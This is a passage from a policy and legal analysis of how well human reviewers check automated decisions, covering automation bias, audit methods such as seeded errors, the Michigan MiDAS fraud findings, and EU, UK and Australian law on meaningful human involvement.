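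Agreement with one's own opinion seems to matter more generally. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Adding explanations did not increase their trust. An experienced officer may be right to trust her intuition over the system. But a fair system cannot be counted on to correct an unfair reviewer, who will tend to reject its recommendations when they conflict with her own view.

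Deferring to a system selectively can be worse than accepting all its decisions. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people, each with 950 innocent people. A system wrongly flags 50 of the innocent people in each group and correctly clears the other 900. Reviewers who distrust group B correct 30 of the wrong flags in group A and none in group B. They also reject 36 of the correct clearances in group B.

| Innocent people wrongly accused | Group A | Group B | Total |
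|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept every output | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Reviewers defer selectively | 20 | 86 | 106 |

The reviewers have made slightly more mistakes overall, and their decisions have produced a ratio of more than four to one between groups that the software treated equally. Testing only the software would reveal no difference between the groups. An auditor who counted only overrides would find 66 and might conclude that the reviewers were thinking for themselves. If the reviewers had accepted every output, improving the software would have improved the results for both groups.

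Evidence from real decisions offers some support for this concern. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky that found judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the tool's recommendations more often, so the gap came partly from differences between judges and partly from differences within individual judges' decisions. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that uneven compliance with the tool had widened racial gaps, nor any link between a neighbourhood's poverty and the share of highest-risk cases that workers investigated. An investigator has to compare overrides by group and by direction, because neither result can be assumed.

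### From the laboratory to an office with targets

Experiments show that wrong outputs can change people's decisions, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a particular office. Researchers make errors common in order to study them. The system was wrong on 30 percent of the later mammograms and about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles. A reviewer whose system errs once in a hundred cases has more reason to trust it and, like the volunteers who searched images for rare tools, may miss a larger share of its mistakes.

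But an office can also make errors easier to catch. An experienced caseworker may know the claimant, have the original documents and be able to phone a colleague. People solving a puzzle on a screen had none of these resources, but the Allegheny workers had several. Doctors in a real clinic can also question the patient. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in actual practice, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors and the chatbot usually agreed, and the result does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

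Managers and targets also complicate the comparison, because people with targets like naviHealth's may follow wrong outputs more often than volunteers do while believing them less. To find out whether reviewers are responding to job pressure or deferring to the system, an investigator can ask them to decide some closed cases again, anonymously and with the original output on the screen. If they now reject outputs they approved at work, job pressure is the likelier cause. If they still approve them, the investigator can remove the output and give the same files to other reviewers. If those reviewers reach the right answer from the documents alone, the output probably caused their colleagues' errors.

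## Measuring whether review changes results

An organisation usually learns only about the errors its reviewers catch, so its error count can hold steady while review becomes much less effective. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, expresses this as a formula. If a system produces V outputs with error probability p, and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, the organisation sees Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). With 1,000 outputs, an error rate of 5 percent and a catch rate of 80 percent, it sees 40 errors and misses 10. If the number of outputs doubles and the hurried reviewers catch only 40 percent of errors, it still sees 40 but misses 60.

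The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, calls human oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). To apply that standard, an auditor has to know how many decisions are wrong with review and how many would have been wrong without it. The figures organisations usually collect don't measure this directly.

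### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no outputs are wrong. A careful reviewer corrects 40 of them and wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct ones, so she overrides 59 outputs, or 5.9 percent. A colleague changes 59 outputs at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random overrides | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Wrong outputs corrected, of 50 | 40 | about 3 | 0 |
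| Correct outputs changed, of 950 | 19 | about 56 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 29 | about 103 | 50 |

A manager who looks only at override rates cannot distinguish the careful reviewer, who reduces the number of wrong decisions by two-fifths, from her colleague, who doubles it.

Low override rates are just as hard to interpret. If a better system makes only five errors in 1,000 outputs, a perfect reviewer overrides 0.5 percent of them and looks almost the same as someone who approves everything. The careful reviewer, with the same skill as before, would correct four of the five errors and wrongly change about 20 correct outputs. Her 2.4 percent override rate would make her look more diligent than the perfect reviewer, but she would leave about 21 wrong decisions, compared with five without any review.

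*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, proposes comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion is reasonable only over a long run of cases. If a system makes five errors per 1,000 outputs, about 61 percent of batches of 100 outputs contain no errors. The chance that there was nothing to correct falls to 5 percent only after about 600 outputs.

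A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence that reviewers are deferring to the system. Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's scores for the risk of reoffending, which does not clearly show automation bias, although the EDPS calls it a classic case. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake of treating a high correction rate as a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

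### Ability and readiness to intervene

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily she intervenes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that every output leaves the reviewer with some degree of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Her ability to tell them apart, which the theory calls sensitivity, depends on how different wrong and correct outputs look to her. Her readiness to intervene depends on how much doubt she needs before she overrides. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score doesn't show whether a reviewer has become better at seeing the difference or only more suspicious.

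The usual measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The careful reviewer overrides 80 percent of wrong outputs and 2 percent of correct ones, so her d′ is 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9. Her colleague overrides 5.9 percent of each, so his d′ is zero.

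If two bell curves of equal width describe her doubts, the careful reviewer could get any of these results without a change in ability:

| Doubt needed to override | Override rate | Wrong outputs corrected, of 50 | Correct outputs changed, of 950 | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.7% | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Moderate | 5.9% | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| Slight | 16.8% | 48 | 120 | 122 |

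If all mistakes matter equally, a reviewer should wait for strong doubt before changing an output. But if missing a wrong output does 20 times as much harm as changing a correct one, she should act on slight doubt, even though she will then make far more mistakes. An organisation has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is before it can say whether a reviewer intervenes too often.

The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy. A reviewer who notices errors but lets them pass may need protection from being penalized for disagreeing. Just ordering a reviewer to override more often will not help if she cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking whether she has access to the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly.

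### Time, appeals and differences between colleagues

Time per case is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be adequate. The seconds per case reported at Cigna, if accurate, are too few to read a patient's file. A long review time doesn't show that the review was careful, because someone may only have left the file open. Time does still affect quality. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

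Records of what a reviewer looks up can be more informative than how long she takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment with AI-drafted briefs. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing a wrong figure, she corrected it. The 16 errors that got through were all in reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line. Reviewers also checked less when told to expect fewer errors. When the instructions gave the drafts' error rate as 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review.

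Appeals, like the reviews of Australian aged care assessments, cannot provide an error rate, because some people do not know how to appeal or fear that complaining will count against them. But *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, argues that appeals can still disprove a claim about quality. If an agency claims that at least 99 percent of its 10,000 decisions are correct, at most 100 can be wrong. If it has overturned 150 of those decisions because they were wrong, the claim is false, however few people appealed.

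This works only if the reversals correct real errors in the same set of decisions. An agency may also reverse a decision to avoid a dispute, or because the person has produced new evidence. A low number of reversals is weak evidence that the decisions were right if the people hearing appeals misread the rules in the same way as the system, as Robodebt's internal reviewers did when they treated averaging as lawful.

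If a manager assigns cases at random, comparing reviewers can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose one reviewer overrides 20 of her 1,000 yes-or-no outputs and another overrides 120 of his 1,000. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a gap. If both received about the same number of wrong outputs, they made at least roughly 100 mistakes between them, because each override above or below the number of wrong outputs means a mistake. The manager can't tell from these figures who made them. Similar override rates are not reassuring either, since reviewers may all approve the same errors.

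### An audit, step by step

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with practical tests. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has attended a course on automation bias, but only a test can establish whether she detects wrong outputs and corrects them. Such tests are expensive and need people who know how to run experiments. A basic one has five steps:

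1. Define a wrong decision, and fix the sample sizes and the acceptable catch rate in advance.
2. Draw random samples of approvals as well as overrides.
3. Have independent experts decide the sampled cases from the original documents, without seeing the output or the reviewer's decision.
4. Place seeded errors, cases with a known wrong output, among the reviewer's ordinary work.
5. Compare the outputs, the reviewer's decisions and the experts' decisions.

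The samples should cover each type of output separately. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found recruitment processes in which a manager weighed up the successful candidates but rubber-stamped the rejection of those with low scores. The ICO concluded that human involvement can be meaningful for some candidates and not for others within the same process. An auditor who sampled only the people hired would miss the rubber-stamped rejections.

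Experts could examine all 59 of the careful reviewer's overrides in the example and find that 40 were right. Her 941 approvals include 10 mistakes, so a random sample of 200 would contain about two. Scaling that up to all her approvals gives an estimate of nine or ten mistakes and a catch rate of roughly 80 percent. But with only two mistakes in the sample, chance could throw the estimate off considerably. The sample is consistent with anything from 2 to 34 wrong approvals, which puts the catch rate between 54 and 95 percent. Her colleague's sample would contain about ten mistakes, enough to suggest that the two reviewers differ.

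Seeded errors measure the catch rate more directly because the auditor knows how many there are. A reviewer who catches 48 of 60 has a measured rate of 80 percent, give or take about ten points. If she catches none, the 95 percent upper bound on her catch rate is about 5 percent, because someone with a true rate of 5 percent would miss all 60 only about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

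An auditor must check about 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no mistakes to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent are wrong. *Counting the Bandages* found no natural errors in 140 AI-drafted briefs, which puts the error rate below 2.1 percent. The paper calls this limit optimistic because the briefs drew on only 20 sets of documents and so were not fully independent.

Seeded errors can make reviewers look better than they are. An invented error may be more conspicuous than a natural one, and adding many of them makes errors more common, which helps people notice them. If real errors occur in 0.5 percent of cases, an auditor would have to spread 60 seeded ones over 12,000 cases to keep the total at 1 percent. The test is more realistic if the seeded errors are copied from mistakes that experts have already confirmed. Even then, a poor result is more informative than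 a good one, provided the file contained the evidence needed to spot the error.

Blind experts have limits as well. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer. Two experts may reasonably differ over whether an illness excuses a late form, which is often why the law left the matter to a person. In such cases the auditors could count as wrong only decisions that none of the experts would defend. They should also choose some experts from outside the organisation, who are less likely to share its misreading of the rules.

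### Seeding errors without harming anyone

The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for organisations that use AI, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. Planting such information in a real person's file is hard to justify. If the reviewer misses a false fraud flag, a family could lose its income, and even a flag the reviewer catches may delay a payment. Asking the family for permission could give the test away.

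An auditor can avoid most of this danger by copying a closed case and changing the name and the output. The software must stop the result before it triggers a letter, a payment or treatment, and someone must be ready to answer if the reviewer phones the supposed claimant. Afterwards, the auditor should delete the case from the organisation's statistics and from any training data for the system. If an invented case would take a doctor away from a waiting patient, the auditor should run the test in a separate session.

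Reviewers deserve to know that their employer uses seeded errors, though not which cases contain them. Knowing this will probably make them more careful, so a one-off test may overstate how well they normally work. If the employer seeds errors permanently, the test conditions become the normal ones. If the employer uses the results to find out why reviewers miss errors before using them to discipline anyone, staff have less reason to hunt for the planted cases.

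### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency has figures for fraud findings made with and without staff involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS compared wage records with benefit claims and could automatically find fraud, demand payment and start collecting it. It sent suspects a questionnaire and treated anyone who did not reply within 10 days, or 14 by post, as having deliberately misled the agency. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment.

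The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that it reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone, and 44 percent of the other 22,589, which the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives an earlier figure of 93 percent, which came from a review of only some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so the accusation was wrong even if they still owed the money.

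The agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to investigators, so we can't conclude that their review halved the error rate. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) mentions contact with the claimant in the staff cases, so those cases may have included more people who had replied and fewer who had simply missed a message.

The review also left out any accusation that investigators had dropped, because it covered only people with a fraud penalty. Suppose 85 of every 100 accusations referred to staff were wrong, and investigators dropped 73 of these and kept the 15 justified ones. They would have caught 86 percent of the wrong accusations, yet 12 of the remaining 27, or 44 percent, would still be wrong. But if only 44 percent of the referred accusations were wrong to begin with, investigators who approved everything would have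 produced the same 44 percent error rate.

The staff may not have exercised judgment either. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a lawsuit over the system, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that employees could make fraud findings using the same "logic trees" as the software. Those rules required a finding of fraud when somebody failed to reply. A consulting firm had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. That change would make investigators less willing to reject an accusation, but no better at recognising a false one.

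The line between the two groups was unclear. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of claimant Kristen Mendyk, but the records showed "batch", the label for an automatic step, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's interim report on 14,454 of the staff cases, gives reasons for the reversals. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the agency's method. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get, so some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence. In another 15 percent, the agency had managed to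 reach the claimant and learn something new.

A fair test would have randomly assigned flagged cases to the software or to investigators, followed all of them, including the dropped accusations, and had outside experts decide them blind. Even that test would have missed the effect of employees' warnings that the system was finding fraud too often. Those warnings led the agency's director to switch off the automatic fraud findings around August 2015, according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

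## Checking whether the law counts the person's part as a decision

If an audit finds that a reviewer corrects almost no wrong outputs, what the people affected can do about it depends partly on whether the law treats the software or the reviewer as the decision-maker. Rules that apply only to "solely automated" decisions give organisations a reason to add a reviewer, because her signature might exempt the system even if she never changes a result.

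### Token reviewers under Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan usually meets this test. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes Article 22 as a default prohibition. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

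European data protection authorities count a decision as "solely" automated even if a clerk merely presses "approve". Under their guidelines, finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and a reviewer's oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies an automatically generated profile without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

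Manuals and software settings can show whether a reviewer has the authority, and the time available per case shows whether she could have considered the data. The guidelines do not mention incentives, so it is less clear how they apply to a reviewer who reads every file but risks dismissal if she disagrees with the system too often.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had examined the cases. The court was not persuaded, partly because Uber had not shown the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and it regarded their part as little more than symbolic. A company that relies on its reviewers to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs evidence of what they did.

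### When the score is already the decision

A person may also review a case after an earlier output has settled it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

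The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's step had counted, OQ would have had rights only against the lender, but only the scoring company knew how the score worked. The Court left the German judges to decide whether national law validly authorised such scoring.

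The Court did not define "draws strongly". Frequent agreement between a lender's decisions and the scores does not prove that the lender draws strongly on them, because a lender that checks every applicant's income and debts might refuse the same people without seeing a score. A better test would give two groups of loan officers the same files, with low scores for one group and high scores for the other. If the officers refuse 90 percent of applicants when the scores are low and 10 percent when they are high, they draw strongly on the scores, however long they spend reading the files.

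The SCHUFA test therefore differs from the guidelines' test of token involvement. A reviewer who reads everything carefully but gives the score enormous weight could satisfy the guidelines, yet the score could still count as a decision. However, the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. The same danger of evasion exists when a single agency both calculates the score and signs the refusal, but a court would have to extend the ruling's reasoning to cover that case.

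Once Article 22 applies, the person affected can also demand an explanation. Hogan Lovells points to a 2025 ruling against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which the Court of Justice held that a complex description of an algorithm is not enough on its own. The law firm expects the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to its digital laws, to at most clarify the rules on automated decisions, not relax them as far as the UK has.

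### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers may specify by regulation which kinds of involvement qualify. The law firm Wiggin asks, in order, whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether that decision has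 legal or similarly significant effects, and whether a human is meaningfully involved.

The UK test puts into statute what the EU has mostly in guidelines, so a token reviewer should fail it too. The bigger change is that an organisation that fails the test may usually go on automating if it provides certain safeguards. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists them: the organisation must tell people about the automated decision, let them make representations, offer meaningful human intervention and let them contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

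This reduces the incentive to invent a reviewer, because an honest organisation can keep using automation. It also requires the person affected to object before anyone looks at the case, and someone who has just lost an income may not be able to.

The details are not yet settled. On 31 March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, opened a consultation on new guidance. Burges Salmon (2026), another law firm, reported that the ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and expected the code later in the year.

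### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act avoids the word "solely". Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, including many that public bodies use to assess entitlement to benefits and employers use to select staff, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The company that develops the system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

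- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on outputs automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

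Article 26 places a separate duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A deployer that tells staff never to use the system's override deprives them of that authority, but if the provider supplied no override, the provider has failed in its own duty.

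The wording on automation bias is weaker than it appears because it concerns awareness. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice still misled doctors despite their training. A deployer could present a training certificate as evidence of awareness without knowing whether its staff catch errors. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

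The Act also contains a version of the earlier loophole. A system on the Act's list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence the outcome, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. A supplier might therefore describe a risk score as preparation for a person's decision. The Act largely prevents this by treating any listed system that profiles people as high-risk, even if it only does preparatory work.

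Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most listed uses on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Whether there was a decision at all

The leading Australian case arose because the tax office sent a letter that nobody had thought about first. According to *‘It is a bad look’*, an article in a tax journal, the office had assessed Mr Pintarich as owing about A$1.1 million, including some $300,000 in interest. He asked the office to waive the interest. In December 2014 he received a computer-generated letter that appeared to agree and to accept about $839,000 as full settlement. It carried the printed name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation but no signature.

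The officer responsible had typed information into a bulk-letter template and had not read the result. He could not explain how the crucial words had got there, according to an account published by Primerus, a network of law firms. Pintarich paid $839,115.43 on 30 January 2015. The tax office later told him it was still considering his request, and in May 2016 it waived only part of the interest.

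Pintarich argued that the letter was already a decision, so the office had no power left to make another. The first judge disagreed, finding no evidence of the deliberation, assessment or analysis that the law required of the authorised officer, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). Pintarich's appeal to the Federal Court of Australia failed by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority held that a decision needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that the letter was only the outward expression. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when technology has changed how officials make them. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

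In Europe, Article 22 gives people extra protection against an automated output when no person really decided. In Pintarich's case, the finding that no person had really decided instead deprived him of a result he had relied on, and let the tax office benefit from its own officer's inattention. By the same reasoning, a person who received a harmful letter might struggle to challenge it in court, because the usual review procedure requires a decision.

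Parliament can avoid that gap by stating in a statute that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, one of them from 2001. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) recommends that legislation expressly authorise a system to make administrative decisions under an Act. It also recommends that the Act name, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility. This is usually the minister or department head, who is "taken" to have made the decision.

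Such a clause openly creates formal authority without effective authority, since a department head cannot know about each of thousands of daily results. It is still useful because somebody has to defend the decision, and nobody can answer a complaint by pointing out that the computer had no state of mind. But naming an official is not evidence that anyone considered the case, so an investigator should not count her as a reviewer.

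### Disclosure, a promised framework and a private member's bill

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make certain decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. Under Parliament's explanatory memorandum, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes it, a program's role is substantial if it is a key factor in facilitating the person's decision.

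While preparing its guidance, the privacy regulator, the OAIC, asked in its *ADM Issues Paper submission questions* whether the test should consider how much a reviewer relies on the output and how likely she is to override it. It also described a chatbot that recommends who is eligible, with staff always making the final decision. According to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, the regulator asked whether the duty covers such a system, particularly when staff consistently follow it. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, interprets the resulting guidance as clearly saying that human review does not exempt a decision from the duty.

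The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) urged the regulator to adopt the EU guidelines' definition of human involvement, which separates real reviewers from token ones. A disclosure duty that covers decisions with either kind of reviewer does not need that distinction, and organisations cannot avoid it by adding a signature. But a general statement in a privacy policy does not tell a particular applicant that software produced her refusal, and it gives her no right to have a person reconsider it.

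Wider reform has moved slowly since the Robodebt Royal Commission called for a consistent legal framework. The government consulted from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* included a framework for federal agencies, with the Attorney-General in charge, but gave no date or draft text. Meanwhile, individual schemes have gone ahead. In June, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published criticism of a disability insurance bill that would allow more automation and reduce protections that normally apply when a person decides.

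Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes one standard for the whole federal government, with disclosure, a right to quick review, and mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions. The bill would go well beyond the aged-care override bill, which covers a single programme. A machine-written summary in the parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that the bill would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments and require them to assess risks beforehand.

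The bill's second reading began the day she introduced it, and OPAX recorded no votes. It has little prospect of becoming law in this form. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards. The article also reports that at least 23 agencies were found to be using automated decisions but only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites, which is a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure.

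### An official with 200 scores a day

Suppose a benefits agency's software scores applicants for an emergency payment from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 40. An official may override the recommendation if a person's circumstances justify it. She handles 200 scores in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which allows 2.25 minutes each. Reading a file properly takes 12 minutes. She therefore reads the 20 files nearest the threshold, which takes four hours, and approves the other 180 recommendations from the screen in about 70 seconds each.

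| Rule | What matters | The 20 files she reads | The 180 she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Whether she has real influence and considers the relevant data | Probably her decisions, unless a court extends SCHUFA to the agency's own score | Probably solely automated, so the agency needs one of the three exceptions |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Whether her involvement is meaningful | Probably her decisions | Probably solely automated, but usually allowed with safeguards |
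| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether the system is high-risk | Covered from December 2027 | Covered from December 2027 |
| Australian administrative law | Whether she reached and expressed a conclusion | Her decisions | Probably her decisions, though open to challenge |
| Australian privacy disclosure | Whether the score is a key factor in the decision | Covered from 10 December 2026 | Covered from 10 December 2026 |

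In the EU and the UK, her power to override is not enough by itself to make her part count as a decision. She has that power in all 200 cases, but in 180 of them she spends 70 seconds with a score, which is too little time to consider the relevant data. An agency that describes its process as "human-reviewed" would be right about only the other 20 cases.

Australian law would probably treat all 200 as decisions. Unlike the tax officer, she knows she is approving or refusing something and means to do so, and *Pintarich* does not require her to think for long. The consultation paper even lists a process in which an official signs a recommendation after "no analysis of their own" among those that contribute to a decision without determining it. An applicant could still argue that she applied a fixed threshold without considering the individual merits, which is unlawful when a statute gives an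 official discretion. But the applicant would have to find out how she worked and then go to court.

Under the AI Act, her 180 quick approvals would be evidence about whether the deployer met its duty to support her, but they would not change whether the system is covered. The agency could reply that she has had training and has a working override button, and the Act's wording allows that argument.

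### The objection that such duties produce paperwork

Critics expect these rules to produce paperwork. An agency facing the UK test could have its official tick "I have considered all relevant information" 200 times a day, and an agency under the AI Act could file its reviewer's training certificate. Applicants would get the same results more slowly, and the agency would have better evidence that a person had decided. If people often miss wrong outputs, as research on deference suggests, requiring a reviewer may mainly provide someone to blame for the errors.

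The objection is also about cost. Colorado's new law on automated decisions is due to take effect in January 2027, and its draft rules include meaningful human review. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asked for at least a year between the final rules and the obligations taking effect. The Australian consultation paper also accepts that covering every administrative action could burden agencies without clearly benefiting anyone.

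Some of the burden is avoidable. *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026) proposes minimal requirements that increase with risk. The Australian disclosure duty covers only decisions that significantly affect someone, and the program's output must be substantially and directly related to the decision. Australian business overlooked both limits when it complained that the duty could reach word-processing software.

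Record-keeping can be more than empty paperwork because the records can be used against the organisation that keeps them. The official ticked every file as considered, but the system's log shows that she opened only 20. Together, these records give an applicant strong evidence that the official's review was a token gesture. Without the log, the agency could simply insist that she is careful. Under the GDPR, the organisation must also be able to demonstrate its compliance, so Uber's failure to document its reviewers' expertise counted against it.

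This reply works only if the law requires records of what reviewers did and regulators or claimants can obtain them. The official's signed declaration in each case meets neither condition. An agency could get around even a good log by instructing her to open all 200 files and close them again. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum catch rate, so a regulator who suspected this would have to test her with seeded errors.

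## Choosing between better review, open automation and no automation

Suppose a test with planted errors shows that the official with 200 scores a day corrects hardly any of the wrong refusals among the 180 files she leaves unopened. The agency could change her job so that she can really decide, admit that the software decides and give applicants a strong right of appeal, or stop using the score. There is little reason to keep the present arrangement, in which the agency pays for a review that corrects almost nothing and applicants believe that somebody has considered their case.

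### Making people think before they accept

Some designers try to improve review with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt the habit of accepting whatever is on the screen. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

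In a study of 199 people, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI system's suggestions. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In some rounds, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In others, participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

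| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points. The forcing designs reduced that loss by 19 points but barely changed overall accuracy. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that when it was right, people were slightly less accurate with a forcing design than without one, at roughly 67 percent compared with 72. An agency might accept that tradeoff if following a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

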